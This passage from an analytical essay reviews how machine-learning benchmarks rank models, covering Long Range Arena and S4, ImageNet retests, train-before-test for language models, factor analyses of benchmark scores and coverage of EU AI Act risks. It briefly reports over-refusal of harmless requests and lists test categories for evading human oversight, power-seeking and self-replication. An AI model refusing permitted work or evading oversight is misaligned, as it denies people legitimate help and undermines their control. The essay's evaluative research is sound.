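Because a transformer relates every piece of its input to every other, doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the computation. By 2020 researchers had proposed many variants that needed less computation, but nearly every paper tested its variant on different tasks. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common benchmark for these "efficient transformers". It has six classification tasks, with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 symbols. In one, the model works out nested operations, such as the largest of 4, 7 and the smaller of 9 and 2. In another, it reads film reviews one character at a time. In three tasks, the input is a picture laid out as a single row of pixels. In the hardest of these, Path-X, the model must decide whether a dashed line connects two circles in a picture of 16,384 pixels.

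The designers said they had built the benchmark around transformers. Some of the efficient variants could not generate text, so the designers included only tasks that didn't require it. They also ruled out pretraining, which means training a model on a general exercise, such as filling in missing words, before it sees the labelled examples. Pretraining is expensive, and they thought it obscured an architecture's merits. Anyone who wanted to compare a new model with the published scores therefore had to start with random weights and train only on the labelled examples. By 2020, most people who used transformers for language no longer trained them this way.

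The ordinary transformer averaged 54.4% on five of the tasks, and the best variant, BigBird, averaged 55.0%. No model did better than guessing on Path-X. Tay and colleagues used fixed settings for every model and warned that heavier tuning might change the ranking.

### A rival takes the lead

The model that broke the benchmark open was S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced. S4 is a state-space model, a kind of model that engineers have long used to describe systems that change over time. It keeps a list of numbers, the state, and updates it with each new input:

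xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ, and yₖ = C xₖ

Here uₖ is the input at step *k*, xₖ is the state, yₖ is the output, and A, B and C are learned in training. The state resembles the running summary in a recurrent network, except that its update uses only multiplication and addition.

Suppose the state is a single number, A is 0.9 and B is 1. An input then retains 35% of its influence after 10 steps and about 0.003% after 100. A larger state with a carefully chosen matrix A can preserve much more of the history. In earlier work on recognising handwritten digits from a row of pixels, replacing a random matrix with one derived from a theory of memory raised accuracy from 60% to 98%.

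Because the update is simple, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, and the input from *j* steps ago has the weight C AʲB. A computer can work out these weights once and apply them to the whole sequence in parallel, which avoids the slow step-by-step training of older recurrent networks. Gu and colleagues' main contribution was an efficient way to calculate the weights.

S4 beat the earlier models on Long Range Arena by more than 20 points on average and scored 88% on Path-X. In the same paper, it was still slightly worse than a transformer at predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. Other researchers kept improving the benchmark scores, and *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) reported an average of 87.4%, with 98.5% on Path-X.

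### What pretraining changed

In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) suspected that the no-pretraining rule accounted for much of the gap, because pretrained transformers already handled long documents and computer code well, which did not fit transformers' poor scores on the benchmark. They therefore added one step, self-pretraining. They hid part of each training input, such as half the pixels of a picture, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. Then they trained it on the labels as usual. The model saw no data from outside the task.

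They first did this with transformers of the original size, then with larger ones that used a newer position encoding, and compared both with a well-tuned S4.

| Model | Labels only, average % | Self-pretraining first, average % |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.66 | 81.34 |
| Transformer, larger and updated | 74.28 | 86.21 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 |

Self-pretraining reduced S4's lead over the larger transformer from about 12 points to half a point. But the larger transformer scored 20 points more than the original even without pretraining, and it reached 85% on Path-X, where every model in the first comparison had failed. Part of S4's reported lead therefore came from comparing it with small, poorly tuned models, a possibility that Tay and colleagues' warning had covered.

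Self-pretraining takes extra computation, which could have explained the gain, but it still helped a great deal when Amos and colleagues gave both procedures the same amount. It also narrowed the gap between S4 and a much simpler related model. On four of the tasks, the simpler model scored 77% and S4 scored 83% when both learned from labels alone. With self-pretraining, the simpler model scored 83.4% and S4 scored 84.5%. Much of S4's elaborate design compensated for something a model could learn from the data.

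Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, repeated the transformer experiment on five of the six tasks and got similar gains. They left out Path-X because it takes too much compute. In one experiment to find the cause of the gains, they trained transformers on labels alone, with the attention weights frozen at their random starting values. These weights determine how much each position draws on every other. Accuracy stayed the same on three tasks and rose slightly on picture classification, from 50.3% to 53.5%. It fell only on Pathfinder, the shorter version of Path-X, from 67% to chance.

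In four of the five tasks, then, transformers trained on labels had made almost no use of their central mechanism. Self-pretraining fixed this quickly, and a single pass through the data could bring a substantial gain. Pretraining on a different task from the benchmark sometimes helped too. Self-pretraining also raised accuracy on the training examples, so the transformers had been failing to learn the tasks, rather than learning them but failing on new examples.

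This finding casts doubt on one of the benchmark's own checks. Tay and colleagues measured the distances between positions that their trained transformers connected, and took the large distances as evidence that the tasks required long-range connections. But attention weights that are still close to random also connect distant positions, whatever the task requires. In a small artificial example, Coser and colleagues found that much of the benefit of self-pretraining came from learning to favour nearby positions. Long Range Arena may therefore measure long-range ability less well than its name suggests, although tracing a line across a picture surely requires some of that ability.

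### A test that worked against its own architecture

This is the clearest evidence so far for the Ranking claim. With the same architectures and data, a change in the training procedure turned a decisive lead into a near tie. But researchers who worked on transformers, the dominant architecture, had designed the benchmark for transformers, and its procedure made transformers look much worse than they were. A test designed around a model evidently doesn't necessarily favor that model.

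Long Range Arena also helped researchers notice an alternative to the transformer, contrary to the history of lock-in that critics of benchmarking describe. According to Coser and colleagues, S4 attracted attention because it beat transformers on this benchmark, and researchers used the same test to develop many of its successors. That work helped lead to Mamba, a later state-space model whose state update depends on the input, and to several other alternatives to the transformer. Long Range Arena's influence has since declined because the more recent designs draw more on results in language modelling.

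The rule explained only part of S4's strengths. When Amos and colleagues tested recognition of spoken commands from raw sound, S4 still led the transformer by 5 to 9 points after both models had self-pretrained. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, S4 reached 87%, while the transformer needed too much computing power to run. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a later survey by Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), concludes that state-space models are competitive with transformers and more efficient on some long inputs, but that transformers keep an advantage when a task depends on retrieving exact details from earlier in the text. Some recent models combine the two designs, including Jamba, which uses seven Mamba layers for every attention layer.

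Long Range Arena gave transformers little chance to show that advantage. Its "retrieval" task asks whether one scientific paper cites another, and the designers made each model compress the two papers separately before comparing them. GLUE had dropped a similar restriction on sentence pairs, so transformers could compare the two sentences word by word. A designer could defend either allowing or preventing such direct comparisons.

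### New pictures for ImageNet

The strongest evidence against the Ranking claim comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether a decade of testing on the same pictures had produced models that suited only those pictures. They built a new test set of 10,000 images by collecting photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images, and giving crowd workers the original labelling task. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures.

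Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order hardly changed. Among more than 60 ImageNet models, AlexNet came 64th on both versions and a popular network called ResNet-152 came 21st on both. The original leader dropped to third, and the model in fourth place moved up to first. A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

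A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would score about 58%, so the better model's lead would grow from 10 points to 11. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had fitted their models to quirks of the old test images. Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new images were a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

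Recht and colleagues also included methods from before the rise of convolutional networks. The older method tested on ImageNet scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the new ones, and ranked at the bottom, in 65th place, on both. However, the version they used was considerably weaker than the one its inventors had entered in the 2012 contest.

The new test set had the same categories as the old one, and most of the models had learned from ImageNet's training images. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed much more. It kept ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 training images for each, but used nouns that do not appear in ImageNet. These categories are deliberately unrelated to each other, whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dog. Salaudeen and Hardt took the pictures from a huge collection of web images and assigned each one to a category by comparing its caption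 with the noun's dictionary definition, without anyone checking the labels. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

The first version of the study compared six landmark designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and a revised version added three more, including a transformer for images. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design from scratch on ImageNot and took the ImageNet ranking from existing trained models. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on, so the comparison does not depend on how well a trained network transfers between the two datasets. Because they knew what ranking to expect and could have kept adjusting the settings until it appeared, they set the same tuning budget for every model in advance.

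All nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. The best model scored about 60% on ImageNot and 85% on ImageNet, while AlexNet scored about 40% on ImageNot and 57% on ImageNet. Each design's relative improvement over AlexNet was also nearly the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that if researchers had used ImageNot from the start, they would probably have recognised the same designs as advances.

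For these designs, that conclusion is convincing. It is strong evidence that ImageNet's particular photographs or categories did not decide which network won. It is weaker evidence about the effects of what the two datasets share, which includes about a million labelled training images and a single category per picture. Dotan and Milli argued that the *size* of the dataset favoured deep learning, and ImageNot keeps the size constant. A test of their argument would use a few hundred images per task and include methods designed for small datasets.

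The ImageNot results conflict less than they seem to with the filtering experiments, in which the choice of adversary often changed the models' ranking. The leading models in those experiments were within two points of each other, while scores on ImageNot ranged from 40% to 60%. Small changes to a test can easily reorder models that are nearly equal, but it takes a much larger change to put AlexNet above a network from ten years later.

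### Pictures that did not come from the web

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 designs on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The tasks were identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, grading eye disease from scans, classifying proteins in microscope images, detecting skin cancer, diagnosing diseased cassava leaves, and sorting satellite images. The designs ranged from AlexNet to recent networks and included three transformers. All 19 were pretrained on ImageNet and then carefully tuned for each task.

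Early progress on ImageNet carried over to the other datasets, but later progress mostly did not. Among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, a score ten points higher was associated with a gain of half a point or less on four of the six datasets, and about one point on the wildlife photographs and three on the proteins.

Of the four tasks, at least the eye scans still left room for improvement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians, a 50-layer ResNet scored 0.896 once Fang and colleagues had added more training data, larger images and random changes of colour and angle. The 152-layer version, which is better on ImageNet, scored slightly lower, at 0.890, with the same additions. The winning entry in a public contest on these scans had reached 0.936.

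Fang and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found much closer agreement between ImageNet and other datasets, and that all 12 datasets in the best known of these studies came from the web. ImageNot also came from the web. Its pictures show very different things from ImageNet's, but people took both sets for other reasons and posted them online. The stable ranking may therefore hold for web pictures but break down for medical scans or satellite images.

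The newer designs did at least as well as the old ones on most of these tasks, so the ranking did not reverse. The results are better evidence for the Attention claim. A hospital that wanted to grade eye scans would have gained more from work on training data than from several years of architectural progress on ImageNet, but only the architectures appeared on the leaderboard.

### Giving every language model the same preparation

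Language models are harder to compare because their developers train them on different material, often with popular benchmarks in mind. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from training on the actual test questions, which is cheating. For example, a developer may add many multiple-choice questions to the training data to prepare a model for that type of test.

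Hardt recommends giving models equal practice by fine-tuning them all on the same material before comparing them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, newer models had appeared to get more accuracy than older ones from the same amount of training computation. After this adjustment, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, old and new models followed the same curve. One family of models may therefore appear better than another because it has had more practice. Benchmarks can affect rankings in this way even when the test itself is unbiased, because developers adapt their models to it.

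In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Zhang (2026) reports that without it, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.52, which means they agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time, ignoring ties. After each model had trained on the benchmark's own practice examples, the correlation rose to 0.76, according to Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers. The extra training therefore raised agreement to about 88% and halved the disagreement.

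Much of the apparent difference between benchmarks therefore came from how well each model had been prepared for them, which weakens the argument that the choice of benchmark is a lottery. But a company choosing a model to use without further training still faces the less consistent rankings. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend their method for judging what a model could do after adaptation.

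With this method, researchers must also choose the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up, describes a version that needs no separate training data and uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards. In that paper, rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed at first but came much closer after this treatment. On a reasoning benchmark, this version was also more stable than ordinary fine-tuning.

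Both Long Range Arena and these studies suggest that preparation can matter as much as the questions. On Long Range Arena, self-pretraining raised the scores of transformers far more than those of S4, which changed how the two architectures compared. The language-model studies set out to compare models rather than architectures, and they don't show whether another architecture would gain or lose ground to the transformer with equal preparation.

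### Why a stable ranking can miss an ability

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a benchmark's main purpose is to rank models correctly, and they explain why rankings can stay the same when scores change. If a quarter of a test's answer key were replaced with random answers, two models that score 80% and 60% on the original would score about 60% and 45% on the altered copy. The scores would fall, but both copies would measure the same ability and rank the models in the same order.

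The same reasoning limits what a stable ranking can prove. Agreement between two tests suggests that they measure the same thing, but it might be the wrong thing, or only part of the right one. Suppose three image models recognise 60%, 75% and 90% of objects, and each counts the objects correctly in 20% of pictures. On a test that is half recognition and half counting, they score 40, 47.5 and 55. This is the same order as on a test of recognition alone, and any other mixture of the two would also preserve it. A researcher who looked only at the ranking could rebuild the test ten times this way without learning that all three models count poorly.

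A fourth model with a different design might recognise 50% of objects and count correctly in 80% of pictures. It would come last on the recognition test but first on the mixed one, with 65. Researchers would notice it only if the test's designer had thought to include counting. A stable ranking among designs with the same strengths is therefore weak evidence of how a design with different strengths would rank. The HANS experiment showed part of this problem with real models. BERT led the other models on ordinary inference questions, but all of them failed the questions for which their shared shortcut gave the wrong answer.

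Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish three conclusions that people draw from a good ImageNet score: that a model will do well on new images of the same kind, on other image-classification problems, or at image classification in general. Each needs more support than the one before. The rebuilt test set supports even the first only in part, because the models' scores fell although their order held. ImageNot supports the second for the order of designs on large collections of web pictures, but Fang and colleagues' results are evidence against extending it to scans and satellite images. Re-testing alone cannot establish the third, which also requires an account of what image classification includes.

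Nobody has run the comparison with an abandoned method. The hardest part would be matching the years of design work that convolutional networks received after 2012 and their rivals did not. Computing costs don't explain the gap, since Salaudeen and Hardt estimate that their final from-scratch training runs on ImageNot took about 800 hours of GPU time, which many university laboratories could afford.

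## Statistical studies of what benchmark scores have in common

Re-testing shows whether a ranking stays the same on a different test. A large table of many models' scores on many benchmarks can also show whether benchmarks with different names measure different things. In such tables, most capability benchmarks rank language models in much the same order, whatever their labels, while many safety benchmarks with the same label rank them differently. It is harder to tell why the capability scores rise and fall together, partly because almost every model in the tables is a transformer.

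### Convergent validity, discriminant validity and common factors

In an invented example with three benchmarks, logic puzzles and word problems both carry the label "reasoning", and an exam on medical facts carries the label "knowledge". A rank correlation again measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models.

A test has convergent validity if its results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same ability. It has discriminant validity if they correlate less with the results of tests of different abilities. For example, a set of puzzles and a set of word problems might both be labelled reasoning tests, and a medical exam a test of medical knowledge. If the puzzles and word problems correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with the medical exam at 0.3, the results fit the labels. If all three correlations are 0.8, the reasoning tests have convergent validity, but the results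 don't distinguish reasoning from medical knowledge. If the puzzles correlate at 0.8 with the medical exam and only 0.3 with the word problems, the puzzles are probably mislabelled.

A common factor is a single hidden quantity that would explain why scores correlate. In the simplest version, a model's score on benchmark *j*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

zⱼ = λⱼ f + eⱼ

f is the model's level on the factor, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and eⱼ is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the factor would account for about 65% of the variation in scores. One factor can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations exactly, so researchers need more than three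 benchmarks to test whether a single factor explains the scores.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, mostly by how the designers had described them. They then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings of the models were unreliable. In one of the eight, a set of simple puzzles called bAbI, the instructions required one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

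Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed with each other. For safety benchmarks with the same label, the average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of refusal or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The difference was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models did not cause the gap.

The safety tests may still be good despite their weak agreement. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate. But because the tests agree weakly, a developer can't predict much from a good result on one bias benchmark about how the model would do on another.

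The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Two benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly on average as two with the same label (a difference of 0.00), once summarisation, which did stand apart, was left out. This may be partly because Desai and colleagues allowed only five tokens (short pieces of text) for a multiple-choice answer, so many models had no room to write out their reasoning on tests such as law-school logic problems.

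The scores clearly separated one pair of safety labels, refusal and over-refusal. Designers built over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that reject harmless requests, a fault that refusal benchmarks cannot detect. Scores on the two kinds of benchmark correlated at −0.42, so models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones.

BBQ, a test of social bias, is the clearest example of a benchmark whose label may be wrong. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An improvement in BBQ accuracy could therefore come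 entirely from better reasoning. According to Desai and colleagues, it was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. These scores also depended much more on the benchmark's design than on whether they measured racial or gender bias. The correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores from different benchmarks that were both for race or both for gender.

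Desai and colleagues also report that response format and scoring predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the label did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. This would support the suspicion that formats chosen for current models affect the results, but the comparison is weak. It covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, but only refusal tests used a language model as the judge, and all but one of them did. The analysis could therefore hardly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, behaved more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal tests, which is suggestive but only a single case.

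### Safety scores that follow capability

An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. These benchmarks may therefore measure general capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model, see its safety score rise, and present the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the study's title refers to.

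A safety improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If stronger models give fewer false answers, their users benefit. But the score can't show whether safety research contributed anything beyond what a bigger model would have achieved anyway. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since one that produced random numbers would have a low correlation too.

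Desai and colleagues found a small tendency in the same direction in benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Ignoring sign, these benchmarks' correlations with capability tests were on average only 0.04 stronger than their correlations with tests of other safety concepts.

For some benchmarks, the relationship is almost built in. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Desai and colleagues counted correct answers as unsafe, so models with more of this knowledge tended to look less safe. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. Its score therefore combined its hazardous knowledge, which a dangerous-capability evaluation needs to measure, with its willingness to answer, which an alignment evaluation needs to measure.

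### One large factor, and perhaps some smaller ones

Several teams have found a large common factor in capability scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which benchmark scores had an average correlation of 0.73 and one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the usual figure for tests of human intelligence.

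Krakauer argues that language models have recently become more specialised. On four benchmarks, the largest factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The 64% figure comes from four models, too few to support a trend. Saturation could also produce the drop, because correlations shrink when all the leading models have nearly the same score.

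In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four of its benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, which has models do professional tasks, and eight covered subjects such as science, coding and following instructions. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve, though some were the same model at different reasoning settings.

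Zhu chose two tests before the analysis. One, the structural test, checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. It compares each factor's eigenvalue, the amount of variation it accounts for, with the eigenvalues that random data of the same size would produce. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12. The next was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data could reach. By this test, the table contained only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own.

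The predictive test hides the scores on one economic benchmark and predicts them from the other eleven. The simple average of those eleven explained about 77% of the variation, and three factors explained about 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. This suggests that the scores contain more than one dimension, contrary to the result of the structural test.

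The two results are compatible, because a small second dimension can improve predictions slightly without being distinguishable from noise in a sample of 96. But the predictive result is not evidence of a distinct economic ability. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, and the predictors for each economic benchmark always included the other three. The advantage also reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, although those fitted the data less well.

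The 77% figure is evidence against the Attention claim. If researchers can largely predict a model's performance on simulated office work from its other scores, they would have missed fairly little by not testing office work. This evidence covers only abilities for which somebody had already built a benchmark and run it on these models.

### Putting every benchmark on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes practical use of the common factor. It gives each model one number, even if two models have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the underlying method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

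score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose α is 1 and model X scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one. The new benchmark must then be about 2 units harder. Model Y was tested only on the old benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it about 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model Z was tested only on the new one and scored 50%, which puts it level with the new benchmark's difficulty, or about 2 units above the old one's. Z is therefore about 1 unit ahead of Y.

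Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI's public index now uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The equation assumes that if one model has a higher capability than another, its expected score is higher on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities, and chose it for simplicity. The index still works fairly well, and closely tracked the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people (R² = 0.85). But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while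 Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

The assumption would matter more for a model with an unusual architecture. If the model were much better than transformers on half the benchmarks and much worse on the rest, the index would place it in the middle, and only the prediction errors would show that it was different.

The essay *General capability* also argues that the distances on the scale come from modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the tests partly depend on the systems they are supposed to measure. Ho and colleagues' method corrects for a benchmark's difficulty but cannot correct for abilities that designers left out.

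### A geometric theory of blind spots

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tries to calculate how much a set of benchmarks could miss. The theory treats a model's abilities as a shape in a space of many dimensions, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. A few widths do not determine a shape, since a circle and a square can have the same height and breadth even though the square's corners stick out further. The blind spot is the greatest distance by which two shapes can differ when all their measured widths agree.

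Its size depends on how many independent directions the benchmarks cover. Wang estimates this number for *k* benchmarks as d = k²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. The value of d ranges from 1 for identical benchmarks to k for completely unrelated ones. It is about 1.6 for the three invented benchmarks with correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. For sets of 6 to 12 benchmarks on three real leaderboards, d was between 2.9 and 4.8 among the better half of models.

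The main theorem concerns two shapes whose widths match to within ε in *m* directions. Within the part of the space that the benchmarks cover, the shapes can differ by at most

ε + C R m^(−1/(d−1))

R is the radius of a sphere that contains both shapes, and C changes only slowly with *m*. If C is treated as constant, halving the second term takes 4 times as many benchmarks when d is 3 and 16 times as many when d is 5. In directions that no benchmark covers, the only limit is the size of the sphere. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't cover those directions.

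The general point is sound, but the evidence for the theory's specific predictions is thin. Wang predicted which of 12 benchmarks would change the ranking most if removed, and the prediction correlated with the actual changes at −0.69 (p = 0.013), in the expected direction. A more demanding test added 27 categories from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The theory predicts that categories further inside the blind spot will change the ranking more. The correlation was 0.38 (p = 0.053), which is just short of the usual threshold for significance and corresponds to about 14% of the variation in ranks. The categories also overlap in subject and share one voting method, so they are not 27 independent trials.

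Wang's estimates of the blind spot's size are less credible. For the set of 12 benchmarks, the sphere has a radius of 7.3 units, so two shapes inside it can't be more than 14.6 units apart. Wang's formula gives a limit of 27.6, which is too high to rule anything out. The paper also contradicts itself. In the main text, the chance that the top two models would swap places is between 38% and 49% under six assumptions about hidden abilities, but in the appendix's simulations it ranges from 0% to 78%. Evenly spread hidden abilities are described as the best case for a reliable ranking in the main text and as the worst case in the appendix.

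Even with better estimates, the number of directions would describe only differences among the models in the table. If every model fails a task completely, that task adds nothing to the correlations because its scores don't vary. Wang accepts that the theory is about what benchmarks can distinguish and doesn't support conclusions about how models behave in use.

### What could produce a common factor

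One explanation for the common factor is a real general ability. A model that follows instructions, keeps track of a long problem and detects its own mistakes should do better at law, coding and office work. The successful predictions of held-out benchmarks fit this explanation.

But separate skills can produce the same pattern, as psychologists have known since the early twentieth century. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and every benchmark draws on 50 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A table of scores on such benchmarks would contain a strong common factor, although no single ability produces it.

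Similar training could also explain why benchmark scores correlate. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and each new generation of models gets more data, more computing power and better methods. If release date accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, the scores will correlate at about 0.75 even if they are unrelated among models released in the same month. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the largest factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the small sample makes the size of the fall very uncertain. This adjustment also removes real progress, since later models score higher partly because they are more capable.

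It seems less likely that developers created the factor by preparing models for particular benchmarks, because agreement between benchmarks rose when Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same practice.

The choice of tests is the explanation closest to model-centric design. A factor accounts for more of the variation in scores when a table contains several versions of the same test, and Zhu's twelve benchmarks include two from the Terminal-Bench family and two from the τ-bench family. Zhu also left out the only benchmark with images, because too few models had scores on it and including it would have cut the sample from 96 models to at most 66. The decision was reasonable, but it shows how a table can end up with only tests that most current models can take. Tests that every model passes or every model fails also drop out, because their scores don't vary.

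The models are as uniform as the tests. Of Desai and colleagues' 53 models, the clearest exception to the standard transformer is Jamba Mini, a hybrid with Mamba layers. One such model isn't enough to show whether abilities are related differently in another architecture. For example, transformers are better than state-space models at retrieving exact details, so a table of scores from 30 models of each kind might contain a separate retrieval factor. That factor would be nearly invisible if all the models were good at retrieval.

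Researchers could separate these explanations by training small models on every combination of several architectures and several different collections of text, with a fixed budget for each. If the factor appeared in every architecture but weakened when the training texts differed, shared data would be the likely cause. If it appeared only among transformers, the likely cause would be the architecture. The tests would have to come from a list of abilities drawn up without checking what current models can do. People should take the tests too, so that researchers can compare their strengths and weaknesses with those of the models.

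The most direct way to test whether a general ability exists would be to train one skill at a time. For example, researchers could train a model intensively on logic puzzles, then compare its coding, medical knowledge and summarising with those of an identical model trained on ordinary text using the same amount of computing power. If a general ability exists, the puzzle-trained model should do better on most of these tests, whereas if skills are separate, it should do better only on tests that need the skill it practised.

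## Surveys of which dangers the benchmarks cover

Benchmark scores cover only abilities that somebody has tested. To find what is missing, researchers can start from a list of dangers and check which ones the benchmarks cover. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and its code of practice, finished in July 2025, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. The best-known general benchmarks barely cover three of the four. Specialist tests cover some of what these benchmarks miss, but developers seldom publish results that outsiders can compare.

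### Sorting 194,955 questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, listed 23 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used in public reports on their models. They selected five that might be relevant to the code: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, the bias test BBQ, CommonsenseQA, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer, expert-written test did better.

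The code also lists 13 capabilities, or things a model can do, and nine propensities, or things it tends to do. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to decide which of these each question tested, and a question could count towards several. To choose the model, they compared three candidates with human experts on 597 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance would produce 60% agreement, a model that agrees with the experts 90% of the time has a kappa of 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so they used it to sort the full set.

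| Category in the code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Power-seeking or harmful resistance | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
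| Automated AI research | 0 |

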